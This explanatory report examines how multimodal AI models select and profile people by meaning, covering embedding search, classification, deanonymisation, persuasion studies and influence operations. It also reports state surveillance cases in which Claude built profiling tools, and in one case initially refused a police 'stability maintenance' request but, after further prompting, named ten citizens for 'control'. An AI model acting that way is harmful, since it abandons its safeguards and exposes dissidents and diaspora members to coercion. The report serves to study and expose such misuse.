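# Targeting by semantic content: multimodal AI models, persuasion and influence operations

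## What is targeting by semantic content?

Targeting by semantic content means choosing people, messages or files by what their content means, rather than by keywords, format, or metadata such as the time of posting. People have always been able to sort material this way, but slowly. Multimodal models, which are AI models that take in and sometimes produce more than one kind of data (text, images, audio, video), can do this roughly for millions of items. This ability is useful to advertisers, public agencies, propagandists and data thieves.

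A campaign that wants to reach people worried about losing their jobs can use a multimodal model to find posts that imply this worry, such as an office worker's comment "third farewell cake this month" or a photo of a cleared desk without a caption. A keyword search for "layoff" would miss both posts and return every post containing the word, including those by journalists and by managers who are laying people off. A demographic filter cannot identify the two posts either, because it returns an age group, most of whom may feel secure in their jobs.

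Researchers have measured how many relevant text posts keyword searches miss. Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, searched the tweets of 31.5 million US-based users for people disclosing that they were out of work. They compared a list of 75 phrases, such as "I just lost my job", with a language model they had trained on 8,838 labelled tweets. About 93% of the posts each method flagged were relevant. But the phrase list caught only 29.3% of the relevant posts and the model caught 76.5%, partly because it recognised slang and misspellings that a phrase list is unlikely to include. The model also identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users. These users had stated their situation, whereas the farewell-cake post only hints at a worry, so the 76.5% figure does not apply to posts like it.

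Photographs without text are harder for models to interpret. In *Reading What Images Imply*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of people and asked who held an attitude, towards what, and which visible behaviour showed it. The best open model without extra training scored 61 out of 100 for describing the attitudes, on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious answers. Its score fell to 15.5 when it also had to label each attitude correctly as positive, negative or neutral and mark the evidence in the picture. Two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.6-Flash, showed the same drop on a smaller sample. So a model can often give a plausible reading of a photo without being able to locate the evidence for it. A perfect score would only mean agreement with the human annotators, who recorded what a scene suggested and did not know what the people in it felt. In the cleared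 desk example, there is also no face or posture for a model to interpret.

Text can be more useful to a multimodal model than pictures. In *From Content to Audience* (2026), researchers used such models to label more than 3,000 minutes of broadcast television, to relate minute-by-minute audience figures to what was on screen. Speech transcripts and programme metadata helped the models identify topics and names more reliably than continuous video did.

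### Selection and tailoring

Two tasks recur throughout this subject. Selection means deciding whom to address or which items to act on. Tailoring, also called personalisation, means fitting a message to its recipient.

The job-loss campaign is selecting when it builds its list of anxious workers, but it may then send them all the same leaflet, without any tailoring. Another campaign might tailor without selecting, by having a model write a different letter to every adult in a city. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) contains a simple example of tailoring, a prompt asking GPT-4o and two other models for a message promoting clean energy to men aged 25 to 44 in the American Midwest. That prompt uses three demographic facts. A campaign that had read the recipient's posts could supply far more, including facts the recipient never stated. Deducing such facts is called attribute inference. Lee and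 colleagues did some of this to correct statistically for Twitter's young user base, using a separate model to estimate users' age and gender from their profile pictures and account data.

The distinction between selection and personalisation matters because we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Even if an experiment shows that personalised wording adds almost nothing to a message's effect, a campaign could still gain a great deal from knowing which thousand people to send it to. Selection is also useful when there is nobody to persuade. For example, a thief with a million stolen files could use a model to read them for meaning and find the ones that matter.

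These capabilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter* (Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues, 2022) points out that software for finding people who have just lost their jobs can help match them with vacancies or offer them social protection. The same software would work equally well for a fraudster advertising fake jobs.

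### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. It defines deception as the form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. Coercion is a separate category because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

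The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, and philosophers still dispute it. One influential view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. That would make much targeting by semantic content suspect even when every word of the message is true, because the worker with the cleared desk is unlikely to know that a photograph put her on a list. But the view does not easily account for nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which most people would still call manipulative. True statements can also be hard to classify. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and there is no agreement on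 whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them.

Researchers testing AI models have measured attempts at manipulation separately from their effects. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative techniques, which they regard as a harm in itself, and also recorded whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often a model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

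An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour, usually one that hides who is behind it. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) define such operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience, and they deliberately leave the truth of the message out of the definition. A hundred fake accounts posing as local residents are therefore an influence operation even if they share only accurate news. A party that signs its advertisements may select its audience and tailor its messages in the same way, for example with a multimodal model, and may also exaggerate, but it is campaigning openly because it doesn't conceal who is behind the advertisements.

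### How researchers measure persuasion

In most experiments, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, expose them to a message or a conversation, and ask again. Answers can also change for other reasons, such as news events or people reconsidering because they were asked. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group that receives no persuasive message, or a different one, and compare the two groups.

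Suppose agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 rises from 50 to 58 among people who talked to a persuasive chatbot, and from 50 to 52 among people who talked to a chatbot about gardening. The effect is 6 points, since 2 of the 8 points would have been gained without the persuasion. To compare this with a study that used a different scale, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 30 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2 standard deviations.

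Researchers use "percentage points" for two different quantities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports effects in percentage points of agreement. It found that one version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, which means that average agreement ended that much higher than in the control group, but not necessarily that 12 in every 100 people changed sides. Elsewhere the phrase refers to the share of people who give a particular answer, so an effect in points does describe people changing their answers.

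*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the results of one experiment in all the common units. The experiment tested whether a chatbot could shift opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Some participants had a single openly persuasive conversation. Others spent eight weeks using an assistant that slipped in arguments when the subject came up naturally. The last column of the table treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote.

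| Treatment | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points, yes-or-no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |

The same conversation produced an average shift of half a point on a five-point scale and a 21-percentage-point shift on the yes-or-no measure. The second figure looks much larger because a modest average shift can move many people from "neutral" to "support". The yes-or-no measure is also less sensitive. For the covert treatment, its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the effect cannot be distinguished from zero, while the full scale barely detects one.

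Some newer studies measure actions as well as attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get participants to sign real UK petitions, while the control group discussed neutral subjects such as recycling. The researchers recorded who signed and measured attitudes with a standardised change score, (after − before) ÷ standard deviation before, which puts each person's change on a common scale. Akbulut and colleagues followed their 0–100 belief ratings with tasks in which participants could make a commitment or back their choice with money.

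The same effect size can also mean different things in different studies, depending on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards slanted towards one option, so the reported effect is what a conversation with the model added to one-sided reading. Hackenburg and colleagues generally compared their models with no persuasive conversation at all.

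### The 2023 forecast

Much of the debate about AI and propaganda still follows the approach that Goldstein and colleagues set out in January 2023. Their work grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021 and a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covered models that write text and excluded multimodal models. They used a framework from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which looks at an operation's actors, behaviour and content, and asked how language models would affect each.

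On actors, they expected cheaper propaganda to attract more propagandists, and firms that sell influence for hire to gain an advantage by automating their writing. On behaviour, they expected campaigns to grow in scale and expensive tactics to become affordable, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others. They also expected new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with targets one at a time and separate versions of an article for each combination of reader demographics. They left open whether producing these versions would be worthwhile, since that depended on how much more persuasive tailored text is. On content, they thought models would help operators who lacked the language or culture of their audience, and would make campaigns harder to discover, because investigators often found campaigns by spotting the same text pasted across many accounts.

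The argument about cost can be put in a line of algebra. Say that an operator pays staff a wage *w* per hour, that a person can write *L*<sub>h</sub> posts in an hour or review *L*<sub>r</sub> machine-written ones, and that a fraction *p* of the machine's posts are usable. A human-written post costs *w*/*L*<sub>h</sub>. If running the model costs next to nothing, a usable machine-written post costs only the time spent reviewing 1/*p* drafts, which comes to *w*/(*p* × *L*<sub>r</sub>). The machine is therefore cheaper whenever

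*L*<sub>r</sub>/*L*<sub>h</sub> > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, that holds when a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This condition is easy to meet, which explains why the forecast was so confident that propagandists would adopt the technology. But the formula doesn't account for whether anybody reads the posts or changes their mind, and Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that the effects of influence operations are usually hard to measure.

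Several of the predictions have since come true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how people abused the company's Claude models, documents influence for hire, fake news sites and personas run at scale, and live conversations held from a clone of a real activist's account. Most of this content, however, drew little or no genuine engagement.

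## How does a model select people and messages by meaning?

An operator can select people or messages by meaning in two main ways. One is to convert every item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rank the items by how close they are to a query. The other is classification, in which a model reads each item and returns a label. Comparing embeddings takes little enough computation to run over millions of items. Classification takes more but makes finer distinctions, so an operator can use embeddings to draw up a shortlist and have a model classify only the items on it.

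### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and items with similar meanings have similar lists. To search with embeddings, an operator runs every post, photo or file through an embedding model and stores the resulting lists in an index. The operator then writes a query, such as "afraid of losing my job", and the same model converts it into a list of the same length. Software scores every stored item by how similar its list is to the query's, and the operator keeps the top few hundred items or everything above a cut-off. The same procedure works for public posts, advertisements and stolen files.

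The usual score is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

sim(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If both arrows have length 1, the bottom line equals 1 and the score equals the top line. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

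Suppose the query about job loss has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Post A, "third farewell cake this month", has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and post B, a recipe for a cake that feeds a whole office, has (0, 0.6, 0.8). The scores are

query and A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

query and B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

Post A ranks far above post B, although both mention cake and neither mentions losing a job.

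Real embeddings are much longer. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a Google model that gives each item 3,072 numbers, or 1,536 or 768 where storage is tight. The model splits an input into small units called tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token in the light of all the others, averages these lists and rescales the average to the final length. Nobody decides what each position should stand for. The positions acquire their meaning in training, when the model sees a large number of pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a caption and its photo. For each query *q* with its correct partner *p*<sup>+</sup> and a set of wrong partners *p*<sup>−</sup>, training reduces the quantity

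−log [ *e*<sup>sim(*q*, *p*<sup>+</sup>)/τ</sup> / ( *e*<sup>sim(*q*, *p*<sup>+</sup>)/τ</sup> + Σ *e*<sup>sim(*q*, *p*<sup>−</sup>)/τ</sup> ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity count. With τ = 0.1, and with post A as the correct partner and post B as the only wrong one, the penalty is about 0.0025, so the model hardly changes. If post B were the correct partner, the penalty would be about 6, and training would pull the query towards B and push it away from A. Most of the wrong partners are simply the correct partners of other queries in the same batch. Some are deliberate near misses, which force the model to learn finer distinctions.

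Images and text can share one space because the formula does not depend on what kinds of items *q* and *p* are. A typed query can therefore find a photo of a cleared desk that has no caption, tags or surrounding text. CLIP, an earlier model, has one network for pictures and another for text, and its developers trained the two together so that a photo and its caption would be close to each other in that space (*Multimedia-Aware Question Answering*, 2025). ImageBind later extended the idea to sound, depth and thermal images. Gemini Embedding 2 handles text, images, audio and video in a single network, so it can also embed a mixture, such as a photo with a question about it. Google opened it to developers in March 2026, according to a release note also titled *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026).

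Adding another medium to a model takes little work. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes adding sound to an existing model for text, images and video by training a small connector to match recordings to written descriptions. The model could then also use a sound to find images, although the training data contained no pairs of sounds and images, because both already lay near the same text. The training took hours on a single graphics processor. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) presents a model that covers all four media with 744 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It is small enough to run on a laptop, so people can run such searches without using a company's servers.

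These searches still make many mistakes. On MSCOCO, a standard test set of everyday photos, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the right photo first for 62.9% of captions. It did so for 93.4% on a set with long, detailed captions. Some of the photos ranked above the right one on MSCOCO may have fit the short caption just as well, in the same way that an operator's vague query fits many photos.

### Asking a model to read and label

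Classification starts from a written definition. The operator might ask a model whether the author of a post fears losing their own job, and request an answer of yes, no or unclear with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model processes the post, along with any attached photo or earlier posts that the operator supplies, and returns its answer in a fixed format that software can sort. The operator then keeps every "yes" above a chosen confidence. Classification helps with distinctions that similarity search handles badly. For example, a manager's post about the strain of laying people off may score as similar to the query "afraid of losing my job", but a model can classify the post by whose job is at risk.

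Precision and recall measure how well such a system works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true targets, and recall is the share of true targets that the system flags. Raising the cut-off usually increases precision and lowers recall.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much having a language model compare the candidates adds to embedding search. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 users of the discussion site Hacker News. These people had publicly linked their two profiles, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. A model summarised each person's posts, and an embedding search picked the 100 closest candidates for each profile. A cheap model then chose one candidate or none, and a stronger model checked the choice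 and rated its confidence.

At 99% precision, the researchers found 4.4% of the matches with embedding search alone and 45.1% when they added the reading steps. At 90% precision the difference was smaller, 26.3% against 54.2%. A separate experiment on Reddit accounts helps to explain the gap. The true match was among the 15 closest of 10,000 candidates for about 80% of the accounts, but a very high similarity score did not reliably indicate a correct match. Embeddings are therefore good for narrowing the candidates to a short list but poor for picking the right person from it.

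Many labels are matters of judgment, unlike the question of whether an account belongs to a particular person. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and several models answered the same 22 yes-or-no questions about what 65 images revealed. People agreed with each other 87.4% of the time, and the models agreed with people 74.6% to 82.4% of the time. Agreement exceeded 90% on objective matters such as medical or financial information, but was only 55% to 68% on race or ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. The models also tended to report private information where people saw none. An operator looking for "anxious" people is therefore using a label on which people often disagree, and improving the model cannot make the label itself more precise.

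### What models infer about people

Before they used language models, researchers predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, search logs and Spotify playlists. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) points out that this usually took a large labelled dataset and a purpose-built classifier. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary online posts without either, and in 2024 Tömekçe and colleagues showed the same for photos. The early image datasets were small. One listed in *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had about 280 images and eight attributes. Some headline rates in this field don't measure accuracy. The 93.55% that Fan and colleagues report for one unprotected model is the share of private questions it answered, correctly or not.

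In newer tests, models have identified authors from their text. Lermen and colleagues gave a model with web search summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name for the rest. These users had all published their identities somewhere, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Having more text helped a great deal. When the researchers matched accounts by the films people discussed, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people with one film in common between their two sets of posts to 48.1% for people with ten or more.

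In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared models with people on video. They asked models and 60 human judges to infer seven facts about the person who made each of 508 everyday videos, which 58 people in China had posted online. Both could answer "unknown", which the models did often and the human judges did only for location. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, with the percentage of videos skipped in brackets. Qwen-VL-Max, an Alibaba model, answered fairly readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw 15 frames from each video.

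| Attribute | Human judges | Qwen-VL-Max, full video | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67 (0) | 79 (26) | 78 (43) |
| Age, six brackets | 56 (0) | 50 (19) | 73 (34) |
| Education, five levels | 38 (0) | 36 (29) | 51 (65) |
| Marital status | 48 (0) | 67 (63) | 36 (90) |
| Monthly income, six brackets | 23 (0) | 18 (26) | 58 (71) |
| Location | 31 (33) | 37 (26) | 31 (65) |
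| Occupation, 22 options | 30 (0) | 35 (24) | 68 (57) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about occupation in 68% of its answers, more than twice the human rate, but it answered for only 43% of the videos. It therefore got the occupation right for about 29% of all the videos, almost exactly the same as the human judges, who guessed every time. That makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models' ability is superhuman. The model's advantage was that it gave no answer when a video offered little evidence. This is useful for selection, because an operator who needs a thousand plumbers can ignore every video that gives no clue.

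Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could infer people's traits from the advertisements they see. Platforms choose advertisements partly by predicting who will respond, so the choice contains clues about the viewer. The researchers used 435,314 Facebook advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had recorded with a browser plug-in. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, drew conclusions from each browsing session, and combined the sessions into one profile per person. It got gender right for 75% of people, age bracket for 41% and preferred party for 40%. It got income bracket right for 9%, no better than guessing the most common census bracket for everyone.

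The census comparison overstates the model's skill on some other attributes, because the volunteers did not resemble the population. Guessing the more common gender in the census was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other gender would have been right for about 64%. The model's 75% is 11 points better than that simple rule, compared with 38 points better than the census guess.

Six people also judged 100 of the browsing sessions. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on education and employment. Its accuracy was 51% on education, against 34% for the human judges, and 53% on employment, against their 38%. On gender it roughly matched them (75% against 74%). Neither the people nor the model did well on income. The comparison isn't quite even, since the people saw the advertisements themselves and the models received written descriptions of them. The researchers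 estimated that the automated analysis was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than the human one.

Models identify personal details much more reliably when the details are stated than when they must be inferred. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) invented 50 smartphone users and placed their details in screenshots from 16 apps, of the kind an AI assistant captures while using a phone. Each sequence of about 11 screenshots contained seven to ten private details. GPT-5-mini recovered 83.3% of the facts stated on screen, such as a name or phone number, but only 59.1% of those it had to infer, such as interests. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 58.9% and 25.9%. Simpler tools can often find stated facts, so models are most useful to an operator for facts that must be inferred, where they are much less reliable.

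People are also poor judges of what they reveal. In a small study, Cen and colleagues asked 16 participants how exposed various details were in the screenshots. When participants rated a detail as not exposed or were unsure, models had inferred it correctly 32% of the time.

A profile also requires linking scattered items to one person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested this with 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. They asked models to work out, for example, whether a face in one picture belonged with an address in another. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 0.87 out of 1, and a version an eighth of its size scored about the same. GPT-5 scored only 0.46 because it refused about 45% of the tasks, but it was right 91% of the time when it answered. A low score can therefore reflect a developer's safeguards rather than a lack of ability.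 The invented records were tidier than real ones, with consistent details and a true link to find in each case, so these scores are probably higher than they would be on a real person's posts.

### When true targets are rare

Benchmarks usually ask about people for whom there is a right answer to find. An operator searching a whole platform faces a different problem, since almost everyone on it is irrelevant. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 accounts are true targets, and that a classifier finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It finds 900 true targets. It also flags 2% of the other 999,000 accounts, which is 19,980 people. The precision is

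900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

More than 95% of the people on the list do not belong there, although the classifier was right about 98% of all accounts.

The effect of a second check is easier to see with odds. Before any classification, the odds that a given account is a target are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates, 90% ÷ 2% = 45, which gives about 0.045 to 1. If a second classifier with the same rates checks the flagged accounts, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 45 again, to about 2 to 1, or a precision of 67%. The list now holds 810 targets and about 400 other accounts.

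But errors are rarely independent, because classifiers tend to misread the same posts. Two models will both mistake a novelist for a target if she publishes a first-person scene about being laid off, or a woman who writes about her brother's dismissal without saying it is his. If the second classifier wrongly flags half of the people the first one wrongly flagged, instead of 2% of them, precision rises only from 4.3% to 7.5%.

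| Procedure | True targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Two passes, independent errors | 810 | about 400 | 67% |
| Two passes, half the false flags repeated | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| One strict pass: finds 45%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

Studies have found that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so using a more accurate second model to check the first may make the check less independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*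 (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer to almost every question.

Different models also tend to make the same errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models' errors correlated across questions at about 0.64 to 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. None of these experiments involved flagging accounts, so they don't measure the repeat rate needed for the table, but they suggest that the 67% is a best case.

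An operator does better to look at new evidence, such as a person's other posts, or to raise the cut-off and accept a shorter list, as in the last row of the table, than to ask another model the same question. Lermen and colleagues took the second approach when they judged their methods by how many people they could find at 99% precision. They note that most of their tests assume every person has a match, and that if matches are very rare, any guess is likely to be wrong.

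A strict cut-off works best for things people say outright. Lee and colleagues' job-loss classifier had a precision of about 93%. If one tweet in a thousand were relevant, it could keep that precision only if it flagged no more than about 6 in every 100,000 irrelevant tweets. A model seems unlikely to come near that rate for an unstated worry, because human readers would disagree about many cases.

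### What the errors cost

A list can save a marketer money even if only 4% of the people on it are true targets. If each message costs one cent, writing to all one million accounts would cost $10,000, or $10 for each of the 1,000 true targets. Writing to the 20,880 flagged accounts would cost about $209, or 23 cents for each of the 900 targets among them. Targets are 43 times as common in the flagged group as on the whole platform. The other 19,980 people receive an irrelevant advertisement, which most of them will ignore, and the marketer can tell from the responses whether the list was worth using.

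If a security service runs the same classifier to find people who may be planning violence, the 19,980 errors are people whom officers may watch, question or stop at a border because of something they posted. They are unlikely to learn which post it was, so they can't explain it. The service also gets much weaker feedback than the marketer, because when a flagged person does nothing violent, it may not be able to tell whether the classifier was wrong or surveillance prevented an attack.

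Human review helps only if reviewers have enough time and examine the evidence themselves. At ten minutes a file, 20,880 files would take one analyst 3,480 hours, or about two years of work. A hurried analyst may rely on the model's stated reasons, which can be wrong even when they sound sensible. Zhang and colleagues tested such reasons by hiding the objects that models had cited and running the inference again. Common objects such as mobile phones sometimes made the inferences less accurate, even when the model had cited them as important evidence.

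Going to a different institution may not help a wrongly listed person either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit, so not all of the exclusion was error. But where the models share a mistake, a person wrongly flagged by one institution is likely to be wrongly flagged by the next.

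## Who has used models to find and profile people?

Security agencies and their suppliers already use language models to decide whom to watch. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Its surveillance chapter covers operations that the company found and shut down between January and July of that year. State bodies, their contractors and a commercial vendor ran these operations. Some used Claude to read posts and messages and pick out people, while others mainly used it to write surveillance software.

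### Sorting posts into profiles

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The company linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The groups overlap, since a young soldier in Tehran fits three of them, so even a label with a high confidence rating could be of little use to the client.

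The platform also sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. It turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic that broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives. The same operator had more than 255 fake accounts and used Claude to write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suspects the posts were meant to make the accounts look trustworthy to the communities they would later infiltrate.

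Two Iranian units worked on a larger scale. One analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude and selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The unit asked Claude to assess opposition sentiment in the posts, which requires reading for meaning. But it also used social network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom and doesn't require understanding what they write. Anthropic does not say how much each method contributed or how many of the 39 accounts the unit already knew about, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the model selects accounts.

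The same unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude mostly to write software. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but fulfilled many requests for the software that made profiling possible. Both units fed information into a central case-management system called Arman. Each person's file there had a tab labelled "action" and listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

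Some operators had already chosen their targets and only wanted to profile them. One Iran-linked operator used Claude to run a tool that gathered public information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list.

### Searching for leverage

A China-based operation used Claude to find people it could recruit as informants. It was interested in Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, who had joined units of the new Syrian army. The operator used separate software to copy messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, linked accounts across platforms, and profiled people who seemed vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment.

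The operator also picked out people who had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone who can coordinate with security services inside China could use these relatives as leverage. Threatening relatives in China is a well-known practice. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, by Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues at the Citizen Lab (2026), describes it as a specific feature of the Chinese government's monitoring of people abroad. The Citizen Lab is a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society.

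After selecting people, the operator began contacting them. Claude scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not know. It translated replies as they arrived and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military terms. The operator offered people money for information about the armed units. Claude refused several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

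Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on religious figures across Asia, including Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and people connected with Falun Gong. Its templates covered each target's activities related to China, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", an official term for leverage. The operators had already chosen their targets and used Claude to search the material for weaknesses.

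Anthropic also banned a cluster of accounts linked to Chinese municipal police and state security. A cyber police unit used Claude to track online sentiment and query a government surveillance database. A police academy student linked to that unit asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Anthropic does not say whether Claude picked the 10 people out of the source material or the student supplied their names.

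A local state security bureau in the same cluster produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It also wrote a manual so colleagues could use the same method.

A different Chinese operation used Claude to score content for political sensitivity. Its operator gave Claude 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article, rewrote it in official vocabulary ("Taiwan authorities" for "Taiwan government") and put it into a briefing for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement action that only a state could take. Anthropic's case descriptions put this scoring and the choice of people for "control" in separate operations, although Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, presents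 them as steps in one process. The cases are therefore not evidence of a system that scores posts and then picks the people whose posts score highest.

### What changed for the operators

Anthropic reports that the religious affairs operation once consisted of many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases fit this description, since most of the targets, such as Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans and Iranian opposition figures abroad, belong to groups that these governments have watched for years.

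The volumes also suggest that the main gain was cheaper labour. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the 155,216 tweets would need about 431 hours, or 11 working weeks, to read them all. One person could read 30 news articles in a day. These agencies could have done the reading without a model, but they would have needed more staff, including people who knew the languages of the foreign material. The Uyghur operation is the clearest example of the value of language skills, because its operator could not have held those conversations alone.

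The number of investigations does not measure their quality. An office that produces thousands of dossiers a month has little time to check them. When true targets are rare, most of the people a classifier flags may not be targets. Anthropic does not report how accurate any of these profiles were.

Several of the profiles were designed for later contact or coercion, as the recruitment messages, the "action" tab and the categories of "control" show. Influence operations, including one that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, have also profiled people to decide how to address them. There is little evidence of what happened to the people profiled in the surveillance cases. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), by Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab, analyses Anthropic's cases. It notes that Anthropic does not show that the reconnaissance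 led to physical attacks, according to a summary on the community news site anoni.net, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

Surveillance can harm people even when no attack follows. The summary also mentions the Citizen Lab researchers' earlier interviews with exiles and members of diaspora communities, who described fear and isolation and said digital threats led people to censor themselves and withdraw from activism. In 2018 and 2019, before the current models existed, Colombian military intelligence used commercial monitoring software to profile dozens of journalists. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) reports that after journalists at one Colombian outlet learned they had been profiled, many stopped signing their articles and posting on social media, and some left the profession.

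### How strong the evidence is

The table gives Anthropic's attribution for the main cases, including the Malian one described below. A dash means that it gave no confidence level.

| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Confidence | What is known of the aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Gulf profiling platform | S2T, or someone acting for it | – | Pilot stage; no evidence that later stages reached real targets |
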